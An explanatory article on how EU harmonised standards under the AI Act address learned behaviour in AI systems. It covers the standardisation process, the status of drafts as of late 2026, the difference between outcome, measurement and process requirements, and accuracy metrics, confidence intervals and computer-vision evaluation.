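# What harmonised technical standards for the EU AI Act specify about learned behaviour

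## How a technical standard becomes a way of complying with the AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest product requirements concern two groups of high-risk AI systems. The first group is systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. The second is systems that are products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and toys, or safety components of such products, when that law requires a third party to assess the product. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name.

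The Act states these duties broadly. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. The legislators expected the detail to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. According to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, this approach comes from product safety law and differs from that of earlier EU laws on digital technology, such as the General Data Protection Regulation. It is easiest to apply to products like ladders, where a standard can specify the load the product must bear. It is harder to apply to AI systems, because much of what they do was never written down.

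### Learned behaviour and the Act's requirements

In a program that ranks job applications, a programmer might write a rule that puts applicants with less than two years' experience at the bottom. An inspector can read the rule, ask what justifies it and have it removed. Developers can instead collect fifty thousand past applications with the recruiters' decisions, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's parameters, which are millions of numbers, until its scores agree closely with those decisions. The trained program might rank people with a gap in their employment lower than others, although nobody decided that it should and no line of code contains that rule. The parameters reflect a pattern in the recruiters' decisions, and an inspector will find it only by studying the data or running the program on well-chosen applications.

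This is learned behaviour, meaning what a system does because of parameters fitted to data rather than rules someone wrote down. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, list "bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy" among the risks the legislators regard as specific to AI. All of these can arise in the second program even if its code contains no errors.

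The relevant requirements are in seven articles. Several refer to the system's intended purpose, which is the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies for the system.

- Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life and to bring the residual risk, the risk that remains after protective measures, down to an acceptable level.
- Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and it requires the provider to examine them for bias.
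- Article 12 requires the system to be capable of recording events automatically in logs.
- Article 13 requires enough transparency, including instructions for use, for deployers (the organisations that use the system) to interpret its output.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it operates.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in these respects over the system's life.
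- Article 17 requires the provider to run a documented quality management system.

Article 15 comes closest to regulating learned behaviour directly. It is also the article for which providers most need a standard, because compliance depends almost entirely on what counts as "appropriate".

### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, a Commission decision that asks the European standards bodies for standards and sets out what those standards must contain. The current request is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It is addressed to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, whose members are the national standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC were free to refuse it, as they are with every such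 request under EU law.

The request covers ten areas: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements). It replaced a request the Commission had issued in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. The new request set a deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks after it was issued, although CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays in September 2024. It expires on 28 February 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a short timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, confirms that the standards bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the new one.

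An annex to the request ties each area to an article, or part of an article, of the Act. In it, the Commission asks for testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria", but only "where applicable". One of the decision's recitals describes harmonised standards as "performance-based", whereas the annex allows specifications that are "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based". The committee can therefore satisfy the request, at least in part, by prescribing how a provider should work, without fixing what the trained system must achieve. The Commission also tells the drafters to follow the state of the art, which the annex defines as accepted good practice. They need not include the newest research, which makes up a good deal of the work on testing neural networks.

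JTC 21, a joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts from industry, academia and society join it through their national standards bodies. The European Commission says in its published answers on AI standardisation that its officials attend the meetings as counsellors and observers but do no drafting. Outsiders see less of the process. In May 2025, someone who later complained to the European Ombudsman, the office that investigates maladministration by EU institutions, asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one of its working groups. On 27 November 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness.

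The public can comment on a draft European standard during the enquiry, the stage when the draft also goes to a national vote. The national standards bodies run the consultation, according to a presentation on JTC 21 for the Council of the EU. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that anyone from a member country may comment, including people who do not belong to their national body.

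A draft standard ordinarily goes to a second ballot, the formal vote, after the enquiry. Under a decision reported in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft AI standard that does well at the enquiry skips the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary. It saves months, but a real fault found in a draft may not be corrected until the second edition.

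A standard published by CEN and CENELEC gains special legal effect only when the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal of the European Union, a step lawyers call citation. The Commission must first be satisfied that the text meets the Act and its own request. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

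One standard, EN 18286:2026, has completed this process. It sets out a quality management system for providers. The draft went out for public consultation on 30 October 2025, as the law firm CMS notes in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Later that month they announced its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), already describing it as the first harmonised standard for the Act. Its legal effect began on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, the first such citation under the AI Act.

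### How far the presumption reaches

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may meet the Act's requirements by other means, but must then show with its own evidence that those means suffice. If it follows a cited standard, conformity is presumed. Public authorities can overturn that presumption, but the burden of disproving conformity is on them, as the European Commission explains.

The presumption also covers only what the standard covers. The European Commission requires every harmonised standard to include an annex (Annex Z in the Commission's request, usually Annex ZA in European standards). The annex is a table that matches clauses of the standard with requirements of the Act and lists the relevant requirements that the standard omits or covers only in part. Drafters may not claim coverage for a clause that only refers to another standard. Where a definition in the standard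 differs from the one in the Act, the Act's definition prevails. If the maker of the ranking program in the example follows EN 18286 fully, authorities will presume that it complies with Article 17, so far as the annex claims coverage of that article. That presumption does not extend to the accuracy of the rankings or the treatment of people with gaps in their employment.

Applying harmonised standards is voluntary, but some providers can avoid third-party assessment only by applying them or their official substitute, common specifications. Providers of most Annex III systems, including recruitment software, assess their own conformity whether or not they use standards. Providers of biometric systems may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state, must examine the system. Certain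 product laws listed in Annex I also let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, as adopted by the European Parliament and Council, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI system. If the standard for even one requirement, such as robustness, is missing, the manufacturer loses the option unless common specifications cover that requirement.

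Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. A recital of the Act, in the unofficial copy at Springlex (2024), presents them as a fallback for when standards are late or inadequate. According to the same recital, if a standard is late because of its technical complexity, the Commission should take that into account before adopting common specifications. Learned behaviour is a likely cause of such delays.

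### JTC 21 and SC 42

JTC 21 can build on the work of SC 42, the joint AI committee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official portal for standards, counted 44 published standards from SC 42 and 18 from JTC 21 in July 2026. SC 42 writes for the world market, independently of the AI Act. JTC 21's remit is to serve European needs and, primarily, to underpin EU law. It may adopt an SC 42 text as a European standard, refer to one, or write its own.

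The Commission's request allows a harmonised standard to be based on an international one only if the international text is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in 2023, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the Act's requirements and asked for a new quality management standard, which became EN 18286. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (September 2024) reported that JTC 21 had also declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO and IEC.

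Much of the technical material on learned behaviour is in SC 42 documents, including methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, measuring data quality and treating unwanted bias. Providers can use these documents today, but they give no presumption of conformity unless a cited European standard incorporates them.

### The standards as of December 2026

The table lists the standards most relevant to learned behaviour, with the date of the latest evidence for each draft. The standards' numbers and subjects come from Portail Qualité. The stage of each European draft comes from the October update by European Parliament Research, which reported that all the requested standards except EN 18286 were still in development. A draft European standard has the prefix "prEN" whether or not its enquiry has taken place.

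| Number | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management system for the AI Act | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development (October 2026) |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development (October 2026) |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | In development (October 2026) |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In development (October 2026) |
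| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development (October 2026) |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development (October 2026) |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems | In development (October 2026) |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development (October 2026) |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development (October 2026) |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Robustness of neural networks | Published |
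| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Data quality for machine learning | Published |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024 | Treating unwanted bias in classification and regression | Published |
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Measuring performance in classification, regression, clustering and recommendation | In development (July 2026) |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating the accuracy of language processing systems | In development (July 2026) |
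| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing of AI | In development (July 2026) |

Two of the ten requested areas, accuracy and robustness, have no general European draft in the table. These are the areas where the Act most directly addresses how a trained system performs. An earlier edition of the Portail Qualité data sheet listed them together as prEN 18229-2. By July 2026 that number was assigned to transparency, and the sheet's selection of major projects included no general draft on accuracy or robustness.

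JTC 21 is also preparing a technical report, prCEN/CLC/TR 18347, to help readers understand how the standards fit together. According to StandICT.eu's *prCEN/CLC/TR 18347 Overview and architecture of standards*, the report will contain no requirements and confer no presumption of conformity.

### The postponement of the high-risk rules

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. By the summer of 2026, providers still had no cited standard. The European Parliament and Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old date. Its recitals list the reasons for the change, including the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. The rules now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2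 December 2027 and to AI in products under Annex I from 2 August 2028.

The rules do not apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The same regulation also obliges the Commission to ask the standards bodies, without undue delay, for further standards that would let a provider satisfy the AI Act and the product laws of Annex I together.

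The new dates are fixed and will not move automatically if the standards are late again. EN 18286, which covers quality management, took just under a year from the start of its enquiry to the legal effect of its citation. At that pace, a draft has to enter enquiry by about the middle of December 2026 to carry a presumption of conformity on 2 December 2027, and even then its users would have no time to put it into practice before the rules apply. Standards committees also have decades of experience with quality management, for which ISO published its first general standards in 1987, but far less to build on for the accuracy and robustness of trained systems.

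## What makes a requirement verifiable when behaviour is learned

A standard can specify what a trained system must achieve, how the provider must measure it, or only the process the provider must follow. An assessor can check very different things in each case. The three clauses below are invented, but a committee could write any of them for the program that ranks job applications.

- An outcome requirement fixes a level that the system itself must reach. "On at least 1,000 applications not used in training, the system shall place in the top quarter at least 90% of the applicants whom a panel of three recruiters rated suitable."
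- A measurement requirement fixes how the provider measures and reports a property, but not the level. "The provider shall measure, on at least 1,000 applications not used in training, the share of suitable applicants placed in the top quarter, and shall state it in the instructions for use."
- A process requirement obliges the provider to carry out and document an activity. "The provider shall document, and review every year, a procedure for finding suitable applicants whom the system ranks too low."

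Suppose two companies each test their program on 1,000 applications, of which the panel rated 200 suitable. The first program puts 184 of the 200 (92%) in the top quarter, and the second puts 104 (52%) there. Under the outcome requirement, the first passes and the second fails. Under the measurement requirement, both companies comply, provided they publish those figures and an inspector who repeats the test gets much the same result. Under the process requirement, both comply if their paperwork is in order, and the inspector never has to run either program.

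Every outcome requirement must include a measurement requirement, because "90%" is meaningless unless the clause specifies 90% of what, and on which data. It also needs a rule for handling sampling error. If the test includes only 200 suitable applicants, the 95% confidence interval around the better program's 92% runs from about 88% to 96%, so its true rate could still be below the required 90%.

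*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) uses a simpler division. It breaks the Act's requirements into verification activities and labels each one a control (a check on governance or documentation) or a test (an empirical evaluation of how the system behaves). The labels don't show whether a test has a level the system must reach, and none of the seven activities listed for robustness and safety has one. Five of the seven are labelled tests, but an assessor could carry out one of these, "examine whether adversarial testing is conducted", by reading a report.

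### The wording of the Commission's request

The European Commission's request allows technology-based, process-based and methodology-based specifications, but the Commission does not define these terms. On an ordinary reading, a process-based specification is a process requirement and a methodology-based one is probably a measurement requirement. A technology-based specification would prescribe a technique or design, but not necessarily a result. None of the three types obviously includes outcome requirements, but the drafters may still write them because the Commission also describes the specifications as covering "safety and performance requirements".

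The request asks for verifiability, including both testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria", only "where applicable", and the annex doesn't explain how to decide when that is. In practice the drafters decide first, and the Commission decides again when it considers whether to cite the standard. The criteria are also meant for checking compliance with the specifications, whatever those require. If a specification is process-based, the existence of a signed and dated record may be an objectively verifiable criterion.

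Under the standardisation request, drafters who cannot consider every intended purpose must at least offer "a range of technical solutions and options" that the manufacturer can assess and implement. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) judged that the planned standards were not yet that detailed on robustness.

### Verification, objective evidence and the state of the art

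The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, shows what JTC 21 means by these words. A public sample of the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), includes its scope, contents list and many of its definitions. The draft dates from May 2026 and has gone to enquiry. DIN, the German standards body, lists a public comment period from 11 September to 11 November 2026 in its catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management* (2026).

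The draft defines verification as confirmation "through the provision of objective evidence" that specified requirements have been fulfilled, and objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something". Both definitions come from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management. According to a note to the first definition, the evidence can come from inspection, testing, or other means "such as performing alternative calculations or reviewing documents". A provider can therefore correctly call a requirement verified when someone has read a file and found what was required. Whether anyone ran the system depends on the requirement. The evidence for the 90% clause above has to include a test result at some point, but the clause on an annual procedure can be verified only by reviewing documents.

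The draft defines "testing" broadly, as activities that help to discover and evaluate the properties of a test item, and its examples of test items include a requirements document and a user guide as well as a system. The definition comes from a software testing standard, where this breadth makes sense because reviewers find many faults in a specification before any code exists. A clause can therefore guarantee evidence about learned behaviour only if it names the trained system as the test item. The contents list of prEN 18228 includes a clause on testing, with parts on test plans and on testing in real-world conditions, but the definitions alone do not show how much that clause requires.

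The draft defines "state of the art" in nearly the same words as the Commission's request, as good practice based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". This need not include research "still in an experimental stage". Neither text forbids a committee from adopting a new method, but a committee can leave out an experimental method and still meet the request. The definition also gives no grounds to fault a provider merely for not using one.

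The rule constrains trained systems more than it does a mature technology. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe evaluation practice for AI as immature and note that benchmarks often reward surface pattern matching. The definition also applies unevenly, because a provider may build a product on a technique that came out of research last year, while the methods a standard prescribes for checking it come from established practice.

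### Why a trained system is harder to check than a valve

A relief valve might be required to open when the pressure in a tank reaches 10 bar, give or take 3%. That one-line specification defines what the valve should do at any pressure outside a narrow band, since it must stay shut below 9.7 bar and be open above 10.3 bar. To check it, a technician raises the pressure slowly on a test bench and notes where the valve opens. Technicians don't test every combination of pressure and temperature, because engineers understand springs well enough to infer what happens between the tested points. A valve made next year to the same drawing should open at nearly the same pressure.

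Nobody has a specification of that sort for the ranking program. The company wants suitable applicants near the top, but if someone could write down where every possible application belongs, the company wouldn't need to train a program. The fifty thousand past decisions are used in place of a specification, and they reflect the recruiters' mistakes and prejudices as well as their judgement. The judgements of the three recruiters in the sample clause are another substitute, but they cover only the applications those recruiters have read.

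Tamponi and colleagues find the same gap when they try to define robustness. They start from the intuition that a system is robust when small changes in input cause small changes in output, then ask which changes, which output, and how stable it has to be. The answers depend on the use, so each case needs its own definition. They conclude that a requirement has to state both what must stay stable and against which disturbances. In the ranking program, a spelling mistake or a different page layout should not affect an applicant's position. Changing "two years' experience" to "ten years' experience" is an equally small edit to the text, but it should affect the position. The size of a change can't be used to distinguish these cases, so somebody has to decide which changes should matter.

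There are also too many possible inputs to test them all. If the application form had only 40 yes-or-no questions and no free text, there would be about 1.1 trillion ways to fill it in, and a program that scored a thousand forms a second would need some 35 years to score them all. This matters because testers cannot simply assume that a trained program will treat an untested application like a similar one they tested. A valve also meets an unlimited number of slightly different pressures, but testers can usually assume that it will behave similarly at similar pressures. Formal proofs can sometimes provide that assurance for a trained program over a defined range of inputs.

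Retraining the program on another year's applications can alter any of its parameters, and the new version may rank particular people differently even if its overall score is the same. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested. Bisconti and Galisai point out that even an unchanged model can give different outputs each time it runs on the same input. Engineers can suppress this variation by fixing the random seeds, hardware and software versions, but the test then often no longer resembles real use.

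They redefine reproducibility as the stability of measured properties, whereas older practice looked for identical outputs. A laboratory would first measure the system under fixed conditions, then vary those conditions in a controlled way that reflects production, and report the spread of the results. Providers would also have to decide beforehand which changes require a new evaluation, because repeating the full evaluation after every update could cost too much. This seems workable for the ranking program, because two laboratories could agree that its rate is around 92% even if no two runs produced the same list.

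An engineer can also explain why the valve opens when it does by pointing to its spring. Bisconti and Galisai note that for many AI systems, nobody can explain the mechanism in a way that engineers would accept as proof of safety. The evidence therefore has to consist of tests, statistics and a structured argument that connects them to the claim.

Although all of this limits how much a test result proves, a committee can still set a required level, as the 90% clause shows. The difficulty is that the tolerable error depends on the use. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of a miss rate that would be acceptable in content moderation but not in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They conclude that a general standard can prescribe methods, processes and forms of evidence, but that thresholds have to come from standards for particular sectors. A standard for clinical triage, for instance,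 could set the minimum shares of ill and of healthy people whom the system must classify correctly (its sensitivity and specificity). The Commission's request permits such sector-specific specifications.

### Clauses on the borderline

Many clauses are harder to classify than the three samples. One likely form is "The provider shall test the system against a threshold it has set." This is a process requirement, although the test and threshold make it look like an outcome requirement, because the provider only has to choose a number, run a test and keep the result. The company whose program found 52% of suitable applicants can set its threshold at 50%. Read strictly, the clause does not even require the system to pass. If the standard also specified the measure, the test data and the form of the report, the clause would be a measurement requirement. It would be an outcome requirement only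 if the standard set the level and required the system to reach it.

The clause is still useful because a provider that has to record its threshold before the test cannot quietly lower it afterwards, and an authority can ask for the reasons behind the number. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) argues that those reasons are never purely technical, because the choice of a metric and a threshold determines which errors count most and who bears their risk. The paper expects the harmonised standards on accuracy to support procedural compliance and leave such choices to providers, subject ultimately to legal assessment by the enforcement authorities. The risk management draft already requires providers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

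This is in tension with the standards bodies' own guidance for drafters. CEN-CENELEC's *Checklist*, which committees must complete before they send out a draft harmonised standard, gives examples of faults. They include text that "allows users of a document to decide on the specification" and requirements on a company's competence or resources where there should be requirements on the product's design and properties. A drafter could reply to the second point that the AI Act itself places duties on the organisation, most plainly in Article 17, so a standard that supports it must do the same. The checklist was also written for nearly all sectors, not specifically for AI, and refers to the 2019 edition of the drafting rules, whereas CEN's *Reference documents* lists a 2022 edition. Even so, a threshold that the provider picks for itself clearly has the first fault.

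"The system shall achieve an appropriate level of accuracy" is worded as an outcome requirement but doesn't specify what level is appropriate. It only restates Article 15, and the checklist tells drafters not to repeat legal requirements as requirements of the standard.

"The system shall record the date and software version of every ranking" is an outcome requirement that an inspector could check in an afternoon. But programmers write the recording function by hand, so a clause like this is not evidence that a standard controls what a system has learned.

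An outcome requirement on learned behaviour can be narrow. For example, a standard might require that when testers replace an applicant's first name with another from a given list, no more than 1% of applications move by more than ten places in the ranking. People can write and check this requirement without fully specifying what a good ranking is, because it covers only how two outputs must relate. But a program could meet it and still lower the ranking of everyone with a gap in their employment.

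### What the Joint Research Centre expected

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, sets out what the standards should be like. Its views are not necessarily the Commission's official position. The brief calls for standards that are "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" and that describe precisely how to make AI systems trustworthy "in a verifiable manner". It notes that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity. It also warns against too many requirements, especially abstract or open-ended ones.

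The brief also calls for standards that focus on systems and products, because the existing ISO and IEC documents mostly concern the organisation that uses AI. For risk management, the JRC team wanted providers to test and evaluate their protective measures, with suitable metrics and thresholds, to demonstrate that they work. The definition of verification in prEN 18228 would require much less by itself.

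They were more cautious about levels. They accepted that it may not be possible to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and they said much the same about ways of measuring robustness and about measures for human oversight. They asked instead for general requirements on how providers choose metrics and thresholds, so that those chosen are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". In the terms used here, they wanted measurement requirements and binding criteria for selecting the level.

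Much then depends on how precisely a committee writes those criteria. If the standard requires only that the provider justify its threshold, an assessor has little to judge the justification against. A committee could instead require the program to find at least as large a share of the suitable applicants as the employer's recruiters find when they rank the same applications unaided. That clause sets a level that a tester can measure without specifying a number, and it could apply in any sector where people already do the task. However, it would also accept a poor program wherever the recruiters are poor at the task.

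## Accuracy: measuring and declaring performance without a required level

Article 15 of the Act requires accuracy, but the Act's list of definitions does not include the word. The European Commission defines it in its standardisation request as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". The Commission tells the drafters not to confuse this with "statistical accuracy", which it treats as one of several measures of performance. Statistical accuracy is the share of cases that a system gets right, which is what engineers usually mean by accuracy.

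A program can have high statistical accuracy and still do poorly at the task its provider designed it for. For example, a provider might test a program that classifies emergency calls, one of the high-risk uses in Annex III, on 1,000 recorded calls, 60 of them life-threatening. If the program flags 30 of those 60, along with 10 calls that were not life-threatening, it makes 40 errors and classifies 960 calls correctly. Its statistical accuracy is 96%, but it finds only half of the life-threatening calls it was designed to find.

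### What the provider has to declare

Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must give the level that the provider tested and validated and that users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people. Neither article specifies a metric or a numerical level of accuracy.

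In its request, the European Commission adds that the standards must require providers to select, declare, reliably measure and validate the effectiveness of accuracy metrics and levels, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For the emergency-call program, the provider could select the share of life-threatening calls found as its metric, rather than the share of all calls classified correctly, and aim for 95%. Reliable measurement would need enough calls, reliable labels, and recordings not used in training. Declaring the metric and level means printing them in the instructions.

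Validating the effectiveness of a metric is harder. The provider would have to check that better scores go with better results in use, for instance that versions with higher scores get ambulances sooner to the people who need them. A standard could help most here, because a provider can measure a metric accurately and declare it honestly even if that metric makes the system look better than it is.

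These four tasks amount to measurement and process requirements, but the request also contains wording that could support an outcome requirement. It calls for specifications "ensuring an appropriate level of accuracy" and, where justified, for tools and metrics that measure the accuracy of certain systems "against suitably defined levels". The Commission does not specify who should define them. A committee could use this wording to set the minimum share of life-threatening calls that every such program must find. The measurement standards now available or in preparation are meant only to make scores comparable and hard to manipulate.

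### Classification: ISO/IEC TS 4213

The oldest of these documents is ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022, a technical specification for programs that sort items into classes. India adopted it word for word, and the text is public as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023). It defines accuracy statistically, as the number of correctly classified samples divided by the total number classified. The Commission's request uses the word in a different sense, so a provider who follows both documents has to use both meanings.

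The specification also defines metrics that separate the two kinds of error, calculated here from the same 1,000 answers as the 96%. Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the program finds, here 30 of 60, or 50%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, here 60%.

The make-up of the test set matters just as much. In the table below, only the proportion of life-threatening calls in the test changes. The program is assumed to still find half of those calls and wrongly flag about 1% of the others.

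| Life-threatening calls in the test | 60 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 74.5% | 98.4% |
| Recall | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Precision | 75% | 98% | 32% |
| Accuracy of a program that never flags a call | 94% | 50% | 99% |

A provider could raise its declared accuracy from 96.0% to 98.4% by testing on a week when a smaller share of cases should be flagged. A program that never flagged anything would be even more accurate that week.

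An annex to the specification contains an example of the same effect, though the text does not highlight it. A classifier sorts 4,964 items into three classes, and 4,305 belong to class B. Its overall accuracy is 85.9%, while a program that always answered "B" would reach 86.7%. The classifier finds only 29% of the items in the smallest class, C, and only 15% of its "C" answers are right. The F1 score for the whole test is 63.9% if each class counts equally and 87.6% if classes are weighted by size.

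Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and the provider chooses the cut-off above which the program flags a case. Another annex illustrates the effect of this choice with an example classifier. With a cut-off of 0.9, it finds 68% of the positive cases and wrongly flags 2% of the negative ones. With a cut-off of 0.3, it finds 96% and wrongly flags 14%. On the 1,000 emergency calls, the lower cut-off would reduce the missed emergencies from about 19 to 2 and increase the false alarms from about 19 to 132. Accuracy would fall from about 96% to 87%, so a provider that wanted the best accuracy figure would choose the higher cut-off and miss more emergencies.

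The specification leaves these choices to its users but gives some advice. It recommends against comparing models by accuracy unless the classes are reasonably balanced, and it suggests a program that always predicts the largest class as one baseline for interpreting scores. Test data "should be representative of the intended use of the system". Standards use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, so a user can depart from this recommendation and still conform.

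Most of the binding rules protect the test from contamination. Test data must not overlap with training data, and developers must not use information from the test set to adjust training settings. The hardware and system software must stay the same throughout the assessment. Anyone who makes claims about performance must account for the number and distribution of the test samples. The clauses on reporting the source and composition of the test data and the reliability of the labels are only recommendations, as is the advice on two subtler faults.

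One fault is information leakage, where the program has clues during evaluation that it will lack in use. The specification's example is a program that distinguishes native from non-native speakers of Spanish. If different recordings of the same person appear in the training and test data, the program can recognise the person and recall the answer. The other fault is a channel effect. If all the cat pictures are sharp and all the dog pictures are blurred, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs by sharpness, and it would score well on test pictures with the same flaw.

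A full international standard, ISO/IEC 4213, will replace the technical specification. According to ISO's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, the draft is in enquiry among ISO's members. DIN dates the draft to July 2026. The new standard still describes methods for measuring performance, but it extends them from classification to regression (predicting a number), clustering and recommendation.

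### Sampling error and subgroups

Even when the provider has fixed the metric and the test set, 96% is only an estimate. Another 1,000 calls would give a slightly different figure. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty, and the Wilson interval is a good choice for proportions. If p is the observed share of correct answers, n the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are:

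(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 960 correct answers out of 1,000, this gives about 94.6% to 97.0%. If the provider repeated the whole test many times with fresh calls, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the program's true rate. A simpler textbook formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), gives similar results for large samples but fails for small ones. For 50 correct answers out of 50, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if no error were possible, while the Wilson interval runs from about 93% to 100%.

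A metric may be based on far fewer cases than the test set contains. The program's recall of 50%, the figure that matters most to a caller in danger, is based on only 60 life-threatening calls, so its interval runs from about 38% to 62%. It is the least certain of the figures the provider might declare.

Subgroups have the same problem. Suppose that in 50 of the 1,000 calls the caller spoke a second language, and the program classified 45 of those correctly, a rate of 90% with an interval of about 79% to 96%. For the other 950 calls the rate is 96.3%. The specification's toolkit includes Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples and can test whether the gap is due to chance. If the program were equally accurate for both groups, a gap at least this unusual would arise about 4% of the time. This is just under the customary limit of 5%, so the gap counts as statistically significant.

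However, a provider that examines ten subgroups has ten chances of finding such a gap by luck. The specification describes the Bonferroni correction, under which the most striking of ten results would have to fall below 0.5%, so the 4% result would no longer count. The provider could therefore report either lower accuracy for second-language callers or no significant difference, depending on how many groups it examined. The practical remedy is a larger sample. To estimate a rate of about 90% to within three percentage points, the provider needs nearly 400 calls from that group. The standards on bias cover whether a difference between groups is unfair.

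The Bureau of Indian Standards text has a clause on statistical tests, but these are mainly for comparing models with each other. The clause gives no method for calculating a confidence interval around a single system's score, which a buyer reading the instructions would need. Since users must account for the number of test samples, a buyer who receives that number can calculate the interval for the overall accuracy. A standard could also require providers to declare the interval, or to declare its lower end as the system's accuracy. Under the second rule, the emergency-call program's declared accuracy would be 94.6%, and a provider that wanted to declare a higher figure would have a reason to test on more calls.

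### Images: prEN 18281

Before classification metrics can be applied to a system that finds objects in pictures, somebody has to decide what counts as finding an object. A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person, and its box rarely coincides with the one a human annotator drew. Engineers measure the overlap by dividing the area both boxes share by the total area they cover together. Two boxes of ten by ten units, one shifted sideways by three units, share 70 of 130 square units, which gives 0.54. The detector has found the pedestrian if the required overlap is 0.5, but if it is 0.75, the same box counts as a false detection and the pedestrian as missed.

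The choice of threshold can change a score considerably. Suppose a set of pictures contains 100 pedestrians and the detector draws 100 boxes, of which 90 pass at 0.5 but only 60 at 0.75. One measure, detection accuracy, divides the correct detections by the sum of correct detections, misses and false detections. It gives 90 out of 110, or 82%, at 0.5 and 60 out of 140, or 43%, at 0.75.

CEN-CENELEC's *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18281, defines detection accuracy and dozens of other measures, most with a formula that the user "shall" apply. The draft also requires every quantitative metric to be fully reproducible. For some measures, including expected calibration error, the user must report the settings behind the score. Expected calibration error measures whether a system's stated confidence matches its success rate. A system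 that is always 99% confident and is right 96% of the time has an error of three percentage points. When confidence varies, the result depends on how many confidence bands the user sorts the predictions into, and the draft requires the user to state that number. However, this requirement is in a note, where the drafting rules for European standards do not allow requirements, so the committee will have to move it to make it binding.

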